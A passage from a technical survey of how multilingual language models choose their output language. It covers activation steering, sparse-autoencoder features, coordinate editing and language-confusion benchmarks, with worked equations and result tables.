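| Phi-3.5-MoE | 57.5% | 58.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68.9% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 83.2% |

The paper's leading example is Bengali, where accuracy rises from 0.776 to 0.824. Its detailed results for Qwen3 show the same starting value but a smaller increase, to 0.796. The test has 250 problems per language, so these gains amount to 12 and five more correct answers. Both are small for a single language, and accuracy fell in some languages, including by 4.4 points for Thai in Qwen3. The average gains are more convincing because they appear in three models and also on a medical test. They depended on which layers were changed, and extending the change slightly beyond the middle layers made the models worse.

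*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) suggests that such gains are fragile. In one set of its tests, steering different groups of layers changed most scores by less than three points, some up and some down. *RA-MoE* (2026) applies the idea during fine-tuning instead of while the model runs. It records which middle-layer experts the model uses to solve a problem in English, then uses that record as the reference when training the model on the same problem in another language.

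These interventions improve what a model can do in a language but don't choose the language of its answer. Bandarkar and colleagues found the mathematics experts by comparing two kinds of English text, which picks out experts for mathematics rather than for English. The test also scores the solution, whatever language the model explains it in. A model with better access to these experts can solve more problems posed in Bengali without changing how it chooses between Bengali and English for its answer.

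Experts that affect the output language are more likely to be found in the last layers. There, the routers sent the tokens of a non-English sentence to mostly the same experts, while they spread English tokens over a wider range. Bandarkar and colleagues think that a small group of experts may specialise in generating text in languages other than English. But earlier research they cite found that the choice of expert often depends on the token itself and little on its context. If so, the router would send a token to a Chinese expert because the token is already Chinese, and the expert would help to continue a language that other parts of the model had chosen.

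## Changing the output language by steering

Activating neurons can change the language of an answer, but it usually takes hundreds of them. Steering instead modifies the residual stream, often with a single vector at one layer. Srivastav tested steering on English, Chinese and Spanish by looking for a language axis, a direction in activation space that separates text in two languages, and then shifting the models' activations along it.

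### Finding the axis and moving along it

The method starts with pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Srivastav took 20,000 pairs from United Nations documents for the smaller models and 10,000 for the larger ones. At each layer, the activation at a sentence's last token, $h_i$, represents the sentence. Because the paired sentences share a meaning, a consistent difference between their activations reflects the language, including its script and punctuation, rather than the topic.

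Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the directions along which these activations vary most, after subtracting their average $\mu$. Srivastav keeps the first 150. Many of them may have little to do with language, so the method projects every sentence onto each direction $d$ and compares the two languages:

$$z_i=(h_i-\mu)\cdot d,\qquad D=\frac{\bar z_{\text{target}}-\bar z_{\text{source}}}{s}.$$

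Here $s$ is the typical spread within one language. A direction with a gap of 4 between the languages and a spread of 1 scores 4, while a direction with a gap of 10 and a spread of 20 scores 0.5. Srivastav takes the direction with the largest absolute score as the language axis, orients it so that the target language has the higher values, and records the gap $\Delta=\bar z_{\text{target}}-\bar z_{\text{source}}$.

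Steering adds a multiple of this gap to an activation:

$$h'=h+\alpha\,\Delta\,d.$$

Ablation instead sets the activation's coordinate along the axis to its average.

Suppose activations have only two numbers, with $\mu=(0,0)$ and $d=(0.6,0.8)$. English sentences average $-2$ along the axis and Chinese sentences $+2$, so $\Delta=4$. The direction $(0.8,-0.6)$, at right angles to the axis, carries the content. For an English sentence with the activation $(-0.4,-2.2)$, the two edits give:

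| Change | New activation | Language coordinate | Content coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−0.4, −2.2) | −2 | 1 |
| Steering with $\alpha=1$ | (2.0, 1.0) | 2 | 1 |
| Steering with $\alpha=5$ | (11.6, 13.8) | 18 | 1 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 1 |

With $\alpha=1$, the English sentence moves to the Chinese average. With $\alpha=5$, it lies nine times as far from the midpoint as a typical Chinese sentence, in a region the model may never have encountered in training. At this layer, the content coordinate stays the same for any $\alpha$, but later layers have to process an unusual combination of numbers and may change the content as a result.

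### How well it works

Srivastav generated about 1.32 million answers with seven models from four families: three sizes of Qwen 3.5, two Llama models, Gemma-4-12B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. The prompts were sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of translated texts, and each answer was at most 40 tokens. In the main experiments, Srivastav added the vector at the last prompt token and at every answer token, varying the layer and strength. For Qwen 3.5-27B, these experiments covered only selected layers.

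In Qwen 3.5-2B, steering English prompts toward Chinese along the language axis at layer 18 with $\alpha=5$ produced answers in which 99.4% of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. Steering Chinese prompts toward English reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1%, compared with 86.6% for a random vector. The vector's direction therefore matters much more than its length. However, random vectors did make some of the larger Qwen models drift noticeably toward English.

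Steering completely controlled the output language of all four mid-sized models (8 to 12 billion parameters), in both directions, at one or more combinations of layer and strength. The effective layers could differ between language pairs even within one model. In Qwen 3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, steering from English to Chinese worked most reliably in layers 17–23, while steering from English to Spanish worked in two separate regions, layers 5–7 and 17–21.

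Steering toward English worked more often than steering away from it. The table shows the proportion of all answers in each experiment that scored at least 0.8 for the target language without becoming highly repetitive:

| Model and language pair | Away from English | Toward English |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-2B, Chinese | 28.8% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Chinese | 14.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B, Chinese | 6.6% | 82.5% |
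| Llama-3.1-8B, Chinese | 13.7% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B, Chinese | 20.9% | 34.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, Chinese | 11.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 3.5-2B, Spanish | 23.2% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Spanish | 20.2% | 35.9% |

These percentages include many weak or badly placed edits, so they measure how wide a range of settings works, not how well the best setting works. The Chinese comparisons also favour English somewhat because they count Chinese characters, so text without any can pass as English even if it is in another language. The Spanish comparisons use a language classifier and show the same pattern, so the scoring alone is unlikely to explain it.

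Steering from Spanish to Chinese was not consistently easier or harder than the reverse in the two small models tested. Qwen 3.5-2B switched completely from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20 with $\alpha=1$, while fewer settings worked from Chinese to Spanish. The difference between directions in the other experiments is therefore probably because English is these models' default language, not because leaving the prompt's language is generally difficult.

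Ablation gives further evidence that the model defaults to English. When Qwen 3.5-2B answered Chinese prompts, 89.0% of the characters it wrote were normally Chinese. Removing the axis in early or middle layers changed this share little, but removing it at layer 24, the last, reduced it to 17.6%. Ablation places the activation halfway between Chinese and English, and from there the model mostly writes English. The small effect in earlier layers is harder to interpret, because the model may have used another copy of the signal. Srivastav does not conclude that this one axis is strictly necessary for the choice of language.

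### Why strong steering fails in the last layers

Srivastav tested steering at every layer in 20 combinations of model and steering direction. In all 20, sufficiently strong steering in late layers made the output repetitive or otherwise broken. This typically began three quarters of the way through the model, and was clearly worst at the final layer in 12 combinations.

A likely reason is that few layers remain to fit the added vector to the context. At the very end, ignoring normalisation, the output matrix turns a steered activation into the scores

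$$W_U(h+\alpha\Delta d)=W_Uh+\alpha\Delta\,W_Ud.$$

The second term gives each token its own fixed bonus, regardless of what the model has written so far. Suppose the right word, 花 ("flower"), scores 5 and gains 1 point per unit of $\alpha$, while the common particle 的 scores 2 and gains 1.5. At $\alpha=1$, 花 scores higher, 6 to 3.5. At $\alpha=8$, 的 scores higher, 14 to 13, and it may keep scoring highest at the following positions. The output is then entirely Chinese but meaningless, so a high share of Chinese characters in the last layers does not guarantee meaningful text.

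*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of eight methods for controlling the output language, seems to contradict this. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, strong steering severely damaged answers when applied in early layers, but answers stayed stable when it was applied in late ones. However, the two studies measure strength differently. *CLaS-Bench* adds a vector of fixed length, such as 5, at any layer, which is a smaller relative change in late layers because activations tend to grow with depth. Srivastav multiplies the gap between the languages by up to 30, which can change late-layer activations much more. Late layers can thus tolerate a vector that would disrupt an early layer, but not an arbitrarily large one.

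### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model which language to use. Srivastav compared the two in Qwen 3.5-2B:

| Method | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 83% | 100% |
| Steering | 90% | 100% |
| Both | 95% | 100% |

Steering had only a small advantage in the harder direction, and combining the two methods worked best. *CLaS-Bench* found a larger difference. It asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages and tried to get answers in each of those languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the right language and the answers' relevance to the question, so a method must do well on both to score high. Instructions written in English scored 67.7 on average, and instructions in the target language 67.3. Steering with the difference between two languages' average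 activations scored 84.5. For Chinese, the three scores were 60.4, 76.6 and 97.6, respectively.

The comparison is biased towards steering, because the paper reports steering at its best layer and strength but tests only two fixed wordings of the instruction. Steering did worse than the better prompt in Georgian, Kazakh, Maltese, Slovak, Swahili and Tibetan. In Tibetan, it scored 8.5 against the prompt's 38.2. A language's steering vector comes from the model's own activations on text in that language, so it may steer poorly when the model handles the language badly.

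Both kinds of prompt scored only 7.1 for English. For example, when a Russian question ended with "Respond in English", Llama answered in Russian. The language of the question can evidently outweigh both an instruction and the model's default. Qwen followed the equivalent instruction every time in Srivastav's test, so prompting doesn't always fail this way.

How well steering works also depends on the task. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompting with steering by a single sparse-autoencoder feature. In translation, prompting was better. Llama 3.1 8B translated into Chinese 81% of the time when told to and 74% when steered. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 16.6 for prompting and 8.7 for steering. The steered translations were often correct,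 but the score was lowered by extra text that the model wrote afterwards, when it sometimes invented another sentence to translate or repeated digits.

On questions about an English passage, the result was reversed. The model had to answer in another language, with 100 questions for each:

| Answer language | Method | Answers in that language | Correct answers, any language |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompting | 36% | 27% |
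| German | Steering | 38% | 27% |
| German | Both | 84% | 60% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 13% |
| Chinese | Steering | 82% | 46% |
| Chinese | Both | 96% | 55% |

Zwirner and colleagues suggest that steering amplifies the effect of the instruction. The German results fit this well, since neither method worked often alone but the combination usually did. Prompting would probably work better in an ordinary chatbot than the table shows, because the model tested was a base model.

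### What steering does to the answer

An answer in the right language may still be wrong or unusable. Srivastav measured this with 200 questions from ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test of school science, in Qwen 3.5-2B:

| Condition | Contains Chinese reasoning | Valid final answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Told to use Chinese | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
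| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Moderate steering reduced the number of correct answers from 184 to 161 out of 200. In 26 cases, the model didn't give its final choice in a valid form. Of the 174 valid answers, 161 (92.5%) were correct, about the same rate as without steering. If the model had answered the other 26 questions with its usual accuracy, it would have got about 24 right, enough to account for the whole loss. However, those questions may have been harder, so some of the loss could come from worse reasoning.

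Prompting caused a different kind of loss, in which nearly all answers were valid but only 86% of those were correct. The overall difference between prompting and moderate steering is not statistically significant ($p=0.132$). Strong steering scored 0% because it never produced a valid answer, so the score shows that the output was unusable but not whether any of the reasoning was sound.

To test whether longer answers keep their meaning, which multiple-choice questions can't show, Srivastav had a language model compare 800 steered answers with the unsteered answers to the same prompts, without telling it which was which. The best-known figures come from Qwen 3.5-2B steered from Chinese to English. These answers averaged 3.22 out of 4 for meaning, and 13 of the 18 (72.2%) preserved the facts. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage runs from about 49%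 to 88%. The sample also includes only successful, non-repetitive answers from one of the regions where steering worked most clearly. Across the wider evaluation, strong or badly placed steering often changed the meaning along with the language.

A steered answer can be fluent in the target language but get a fact wrong that the unsteered answer got right. One prompt was a Chinese news sentence about the Nobel committee giving up on reaching Bob Dylan. The unsteered model wrongly called the report false, but correctly stated in Chinese that Dylan had won the 2016 prize. Steering at layer 18 with $\alpha=2$ gave a fluent English answer claiming that he had never received it. Averaged over all prompts, this setting left only 0.3% Chinese characters, so it was one of the most successful when judged by output language alone.

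### Steering with a single feature

A language axis is computed directly from the model's activations. A sparse autoencoder instead provides a set of already learned directions, called features, some of which respond mainly to one language. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* tested whether steering a single feature is enough to change the output language of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

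The researchers ran 1,000 English sentences and their translations through the models for each target language. At every layer, they calculated how much the average strength of each of 16,384 features differed between the two languages, and picked the three with the largest differences. They then raised one feature at a time by its difference $\Delta_j$. Because the autoencoder's decoder is linear, this amounts to

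$$h'=h+\Delta_j\,d_j,$$

where $d_j$ is the feature's direction. The edit has the same form as steering along a language axis, but the autoencoder supplies the direction.

They tested the features on 500 English openings, such as "Artificial intelligence is important because". For comparison, they asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B to generate text in the target language:

| Measure | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
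|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, best feature | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Right language, prompting | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |
| Similarity to the prompt, best feature | 0.509 | 0.435 | 0.458 | 0.395 |
| Similarity to the prompt, prompting | 0.277 | 0.444 | 0.595 | 0.477 |

The similarity scores compare the meaning of the output with that of the English prompt, and count as 0 when the output is in the wrong language. Prompting scores low for Chinese mostly because of these zeros. Dividing each score by the share of answers in Chinese gives about 0.78 for prompting and 0.52 for steering. The prompted answers may not be better, though, because a model told to generate Chinese might translate the opening instead of continuing it. Two unsteered English outputs for the same prompt had a similarity of 0.456, so the steered texts drifted from the topic about as much as unsteered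 outputs normally vary.

The results were less consistent for other autoencoders. In *CLaS-Bench*, steering through one made for Llama-3.1-8B scored 42.3 on average, half the score of the plain difference of means. It scored 85.4 for Chinese but only 10.0 for Japanese. Ready-made autoencoders were available for only five layers, which limited where steering could be applied.

### Training data for the autoencoder and the choice of layer

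*Multilingual Steering by Design* examines two possible causes of these failures: autoencoders learn mostly from English text, and the steering layer is chosen by trial and error. The researchers trained two sets of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on equal amounts of Wikipedia text. One set used only English, and the other used 21 languages in equal shares.

In Gemma, the multilingual set gave better control of the language and better translations and summaries than the English set. In Llama, the gains were smaller and mainly in quality. Since the two sets differed only in their training text, this is good evidence that multilingual data helps.

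The layer rule tries to predict where steering will work before anyone tests it. For each layer, the researchers compute a vector for every language, the difference between its average activation and that of the other languages. They then calculate the correlations between these vectors and take the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the correlation matrix:

$$f_\ell=\frac{\max_j\lambda_j}{\sum_j\lambda_j},\qquad s_\ell=1-f_\ell.$$

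The value $f_\ell$ measures how much the vectors share one direction, and $s_\ell$ measures how distinct they remain. The rule selects layers where both equal one half. For example, if every pair of the 21 vectors had the same correlation $r$, then $f_\ell=(1+20r)/21$, which reaches one half at $r=0.475$. The idea is that a layer needs enough shared structure to carry the content across languages, and enough difference between languages to make the output language controllable.

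The rule selected layers 14 and 23 of 42 in Gemma, and a region around layers 13 to 15 of 32 in Llama. These layers also had the best overall balance between language control and quality. For Llama Scope, an existing set of Llama autoencoders, the two curves never clearly crossed, and steering through it had almost no effect at any layer.

However, the rule works best for changing the language. When the researchers steered Llama toward the language that the prompt already used, later layers worked better. The single-feature study also got its best results for Spanish and French in much later layers of Gemma-2-9B, 29 to 36, although it used a different task and different autoencoders. The researchers describe the rule's threshold of one half as a working definition of balance, not as the single best value. The rule can therefore narrow the search, but a developer would still have to test the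 chosen layers.

### Finding features with text in one language

Most of these methods compare several languages, often using translated sentences. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Siddique and Sajjad (2026) need only sentences in the target language and random tokens. They noticed that many features active on Chinese text, for instance, respond to things found in any language, such as punctuation and spacing. Random tokens activate many of these features too.

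The method takes 100 sentences in the target language and makes a random sequence of similar length for each. It keeps the features active for every sentence, then removes those also active for every random sequence. In Llama 3.1 8B, this usually leaves fewer than five features per language. Switching off a language's top two features made text in that language harder for the model to predict, with little effect on other languages. English was the exception. It had few features of its own, and removing them had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that English is mixed up with general concepts in these models, so no small set of features isolates it.

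Wong and colleagues then steered translations from English into 12 languages without naming the target language in the prompt. They multiplied the share of outputs in the right language by the BLEU score of those outputs:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Difference of means, from translated sentences | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| LangFIR | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |

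The averages are close for two of the models, so LangFIR's main advantage is that it needs less data. Its results stayed similar with only ten sentences. Without filtering with random tokens, the share of outputs in the right language fell to about an eighteenth. The method can still fail for particular languages. In Llama, it scored 2.7 for Dutch and 4.5 for Vietnamese, compared with 23.7 and 19.7 for the difference of means. For Chinese, LangFIR did better in the two larger models and worse in the smallest.

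### Overwriting a few hundred numbers

Training an autoencoder takes a lot of text and computation, even if ten sentences are then enough to find a feature. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, avoid this training by editing individual coordinates of the residual stream. They noticed that between Llama 2's middle and last layers, most coordinates change little and a small number change a lot.

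To find the coordinates for Chinese, they average the activations over 50 Chinese sentences at a middle layer and at the final layer, and select the 400 coordinates that differ most. This is about a tenth of the 4,096 numbers in an activation of Llama 2 7B. A second version compares Chinese with English at the final layer, using 50 pairs of translations. While the model processes an English prompt, they overwrite the selected coordinates $I$ at one layer and leave the rest unchanged:

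$$h'[i]=\begin{cases}\alpha\,\mu_{\text{Chinese}}[i] & \text{if } i\in I,\\ h[i] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{Chinese}}$ is the average final-layer activation on Chinese text. In Llama 2 7B, Chinese and Japanese share 193 of their 400 coordinates, compared with about 39 expected by chance, which means many of the coordinates are not exclusive to one language.

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* compares this method with neuron switching, again on translations into an unnamed language. The averages cover French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese:

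| Model | Method | Right language | BLEU when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Neurons chosen by entropy | 72.3% | 21.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 400 coordinates | 91.1% | 18.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Neurons chosen by entropy | 63.7% | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 400 coordinates | 96.9% | 16.7 |

Overwriting coordinates changes the language more often but gives translations with lower BLEU scores. BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, differed very little between the methods. Overwriting more coordinates changed the language more often and lowered BLEU further. The strength of the steering also affects translation quality. At one setting, a Chinese translation dropped the clause "even if the prices are higher", at a slightly higher one it was good, and at a still higher one it rendered "chain store" too literally. The method also works less well in some cases, producing Chinese in Aya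 23 only 22.8% of the time.

Answering questions about a text was much harder. On F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, Llama 2 7B scored 51.1 in English. When steered into German, Spanish and Chinese, it averaged 20.5 across the three and scored only 8.1 in Chinese. Part of this drop comes from the task, because the model is asked to copy a phrase from an English passage but is scored against that phrase in another language.

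### Data, success and damage compared

The methods differ greatly in how much data they need:

| Method | Data used to find the direction | Success at changing the language | Sign of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language axis | 10,000–20,000 sentence pairs | 90%, English to Chinese in Qwen 3.5-2B | Science test falls from 92.0% to 80.5% |
| Single feature | 1,000 sentence pairs, plus an autoencoder | 85–98%, four languages in Gemma-2-9B | Similarity to the prompt within about 0.06 of normal variation |
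| LangFIR | 10–100 sentences in one language, plus an autoencoder | Slightly ahead of difference of means on a score that includes quality | Near failure for Dutch and Vietnamese in Llama |
| 400 coordinates | 50 sentences in one language | 91–97%, five languages in Llama 2 | BLEU 3.5–5.7 points below neuron switching |

The success rates come from different models and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which method works best. The data requirements for the two methods that use an autoencoder are also misleading, because they exclude the data needed to train it. Zwirner and colleagues note that the project that trained the Gemma autoencoders stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, or roughly 20 million gigabytes. These methods need little data only if someone has already trained an autoencoder for the model.

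Direct comparisons can also mislead. In LangFIR's tests, the method using 400 coordinates scored 6.6 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 19.5 in the paper that introduced it. But LangFIR turned every method into a vector added to the activations, while the original method overwrites coordinates. LangFIR also tested more languages. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well the original method works.

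PCA's record is also mixed. It came last in *CLaS-Bench*, with an average score of 15.1. But in Srivastav's test on Qwen 3.5-2B, it beat the difference of means by 24.5% to 11.2% for English to Chinese when both methods changed the activations by the same amount. The two studies use PCA differently. *CLaS-Bench* applies it to one language at a time, which finds how sentences in that language differ from each other. Srivastav applies it to both languages together and then picks the direction that best separates them.

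### Adjusting the strength to the context

A fixed vector pushes equally hard whether or not the model is already writing the target language. Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models*, instead make the smallest change that a language probe requires. If the probe gives the target language a probability of $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$, the smallest change that raises it to $p$ is

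$$\theta=\frac{\log\frac{p}{1-p}-w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and no change is necessary if the probability is already high enough. With $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and $p=0.9$, the English sentence from the earlier example, at $-2$ along this direction, moves by 4.2. A sentence already at $+3$ doesn't move at all.

Michaelov and colleagues count an output as successful only if a classifier assigns it to the target language, its meaning is closer to a correct story ending than to a wrong one, and its wording is reasonably typical of the language. By this standard, the method did at least as well as the difference of means in most of the eight models tested, with much less tuning. However, the guarantee covers only the probe, and a probe can detect a language from directions that don't control the output.

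*Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) adds an autoencoder-based vector only at the last prompt token, just before the answer begins. The method relies on the first word to keep the rest of the answer in the new language, as it usually did when researchers patched Qwen3-VL's language heads for one token.

*Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's current state to set the steering strength. It keeps the steering direction fixed and trains a small gate at each layer, $\alpha_\ell=w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell$, on examples of the desired output. Across nine models, gates beat fixed strengths by 1.3 to 21.9 points, averaged over nine languages and 14 behaviours, such as a formal or a humorous style. Gates also lowered scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning less than fixed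 strengths did. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% on these tests without steering, 68.1% with gates and 62.3% with a fixed strength.

The difference was larger when the researchers steered the language and a behaviour at once. Fixed vectors scored 49.6 on average, prompting 72.4, and gates trained together 82.5. Gates trained separately scored only 64.8, because each was applied to activations that the other had already changed. Controlling several properties precisely therefore required new training for each combination, although the model's own weights stayed the same.

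## Answers in the wrong language

Steering changes the output language on purpose, but models also change it when nobody wants them to. Marchisio and colleagues sort these errors by how much of the answer they affect. Suppose a user asks in Chinese how to make tea:

| Kind of confusion | Example |
|---|---|
| Full-response | The whole answer is in English |
| Line-level | Three steps are in Chinese and one is in English |
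| Word-level | 先把水 boil，再放茶叶 ("first boil the water, then add the tea leaves"), with "boil" left in English |

A foreign word in an answer can be correct. Chinese programmers write "Python" in Latin letters, and many bilingual people mix languages deliberately. A test for language confusion therefore needs a rule for telling mistakes from normal usage.

### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Marchisio and colleagues built the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. It has 2,600 monolingual prompts, written in the language expected in the answer, and 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, written in English with an instruction such as "Reply in Turkish". Models write up to 100 tokens per answer, and a program called fastText identifies the language of every line longer than four words.

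The main score is the line-level pass rate (LPR), the share of answers with no line in the wrong language:

$$\mathrm{LPR}=\frac{|R\setminus E_L|}{|R|}.$$

$R$ is the set of all answers, and $E_L$ contains those with at least one wrong line. A second score, the word-level pass rate, is the share of the remaining answers that contain no stray foreign word. Take ten invented answers to Chinese questions, each four lines long:

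| Number of answers | Content | Line test | Word test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Chinese throughout | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | Chinese with a stray English word | Pass | Fail |
| 1 | Chinese with one English line | Fail | Excluded |
| 1 | English throughout | Fail | Excluded |

The LPR is 8/10, or 80%, and the word-level pass rate is 6/8, or 75%. A single English line lowers the LPR as much as an answer entirely in English. Line accuracy, the share of all lines in the right language, distinguishes these two cases. Here it is 35/40, or 87.5%.

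None of these scores measures whether the answer is correct. For languages written in Latin script, the word test detects only characters from other scripts, so it misses an English word in a French answer.

In 2024, the models differed widely. The table gives the LPR in percent:

| Model | Monolingual, average | Monolingual, Chinese | Cross-lingual, average | Cross-lingual, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
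| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 8.0 | 30.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 99.0 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 66.0 | 58.2 | 46.5 |
| Command R | 98.6 | 98.5 | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 91.3 |

On six languages, including Chinese, Llama 3's base version had an LPR of 94.7%, compared with 12.1% for the instruction-tuned version, so the low scores don't mean that Llama 3 couldn't write the languages. Marchisio and colleagues reproduced the drop by training the base version of Command R. Two stages of English-only post-training lowered its monolingual LPR from 86.2% to 74.3%, while fine-tuning on data that was 10% multilingual raised it to 98.3%.

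Small differences between published scores mean little. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) repeated the benchmark and measured a cross-lingual LPR of 77.8% for Command R, almost ten points above the original result.

### Newer models and changes of language in a conversation

Results for later models mostly come from other tests. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, avoided the benchmark because some of its prompts call for mixed language and its detector sometimes makes mistakes. They used translations whose reference versions contain no Latin letters, and counted the answers with at least one character from a wrong script:

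| Model | Stray Chinese or Japanese characters | Stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.57% | 0.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00% | 0.35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.04% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67% | 1.06% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.27% | 5.07% |

These rates are low, but they depend on how a test treats English. Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *TLPO*, ran the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts on four small open-weight models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They found that 93.7% of answers were free of confusion when they ignored English words, but only 43.9% were when they counted any English as an error. Some of that English consists of abbreviations and technical terms that users would accept, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

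Single questions also miss a problem that arises in longer conversations. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, took 182 conversations and changed the language of the user's last message. The table shows how often the model answered in the language of that message, averaged over German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic:

| Model | Conversation in English, last message in another language | Conversation in another language, last message in English |
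|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.3% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.1% | 7.7% |
| Command R+ | 89.3% | 0.8% |

Claude and Command R+ usually followed a user's switch from English to another language, but when the user switched to English, they nearly always kept answering in the language of the earlier conversation. A default to English would produce the opposite pattern. Claude also followed some switches between other languages much more often than others, including 81% of those from Spanish to Arabic but 19% of those from Arabic to Spanish.

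A system prompt telling the model to use the language of the latest message had almost no effect (7.1% for Claude). Anthropic advises naming the language, which this prompt didn't do, so the result doesn't contradict that advice. Answers were about as accurate as in conversations without a switch, so the models apparently understood the last message. Whether staying in the earlier language is an error depends on the user, since some may prefer continuity.

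### The token where the language switches

The confusion point is the first token in an unwanted language. Nie, Schmid and Schütze studied it in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, using the smaller Llama 3 8B and the benchmark's monolingual prompts. They located the point with fastText and replaced only that token with the one a multilingually tuned version of the model produced for the same prompt.

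| Model | LPR, 15 languages | LPR, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.5% | 19.3% |
| Original with one token replaced | 68.9% | 57.3% |
| Multilingually tuned | 96.8% | 88.8% |

Replacing one token thus fixed about half of the failed answers. In those cases, the model continued in the right language once it had the right word, which agrees with the Qwen3-VL experiment, where a patch for the first token alone usually changed the whole answer. In the other half, the model still wrote in the wrong language after the replacement.

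The scores also give a clue to when the original model went wrong. Its line accuracy was 39.9%, only slightly above its LPR. If all answers have about the same number of lines, the share $q$ of correct lines within failed answers follows from

$$0.399=0.365+0.635\,q,$$

which gives $q\approx0.05$. Failed answers were therefore in the wrong language almost throughout, as one would expect if the model chose wrongly at or near the start. The estimate is rough because an answer of 100 tokens may have only one or two lines, and a switch in the middle of a line can make the whole line count as wrong.

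Command R more often switches to the wrong language partway through an answer. Marchisio and colleagues examined its answers to 15 Chinese prompts and found that five contained English, with nine switches in total. At these points, probability was spread across more possible next tokens than usual. Entropy averaged 1.23, compared with 0.36 elsewhere, and the model sampled from an average of 3.6 candidate tokens instead of 1.6. In one case, the English word "called" was only the third most likely candidate but had a 22% chance of being selected. The sample is small, but it fits the simple explanation that when several words would do, one of them may be in another language.

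Chance in sampling doesn't explain every switch into the wrong language. Zhang and colleagues found that at the points where Qwen3-8B switched, the wrong-language token was the most likely one 57% of the time. But a token in the right language was among the top three in 99% of cases, so the right language was usually still a candidate.

They trace some of these errors to the output matrix. A token's score is the product of three factors:

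$$s_i=\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert u_i\rVert\cos(h,u_i),$$

where $h$ is the final activation and $u_i$ is the token's row in the matrix. Suppose $\lVert h\rVert=10$. A Hebrew token with length 1.0 and cosine 0.50 scores 5.0, while a Chinese token with length 1.2 and cosine 0.45 scores 5.4 and wins despite matching the activation less well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the longest 5% of all rows, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common scripts. This can explain stray Chinese characters in Hebrew, but not confusion between English and Chinese, which both have many long rows.

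### Late layers and the neurons behind the switch

Nie and colleagues next used the tuned lens to read Llama 3 8B's activations just before a confusion point. In early and middle layers, most of the ten likeliest tokens were English, whether or not the answer then switched to the wrong language. In the last few layers, the target language overtook English when the answer stayed in the right language, but English remained ahead before a confusion point.

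The researchers sorted the cases by the language of the output token, so the two groups were bound to differ at the last layer. The useful finding is that they looked similar until late in the model. The failure becomes visible there, but it may begin earlier, since a weak signal from earlier attention heads could also leave the late layers without enough information to switch languages.

To find neurons that contribute to the failure, the researchers measured how much each neuron's output $v$ raises the log probability of the wrong-language token $w$:

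$$\mathrm{Imp}(v)=\log p(w\mid h+v)-\log p(w\mid h).$$

Most of the important neurons were in the final layers. Some of them also help with meaning, so the researchers looked for neurons whose importance fell most in the multilingually tuned model. They selected 100 for each language and set them to zero:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Line accuracy, average of 14 languages | 35.7% | 77.8% |
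| Line accuracy, Chinese | 24.0% | 89.4% |
| Line accuracy, Korean | 23.5% | 40.3% |
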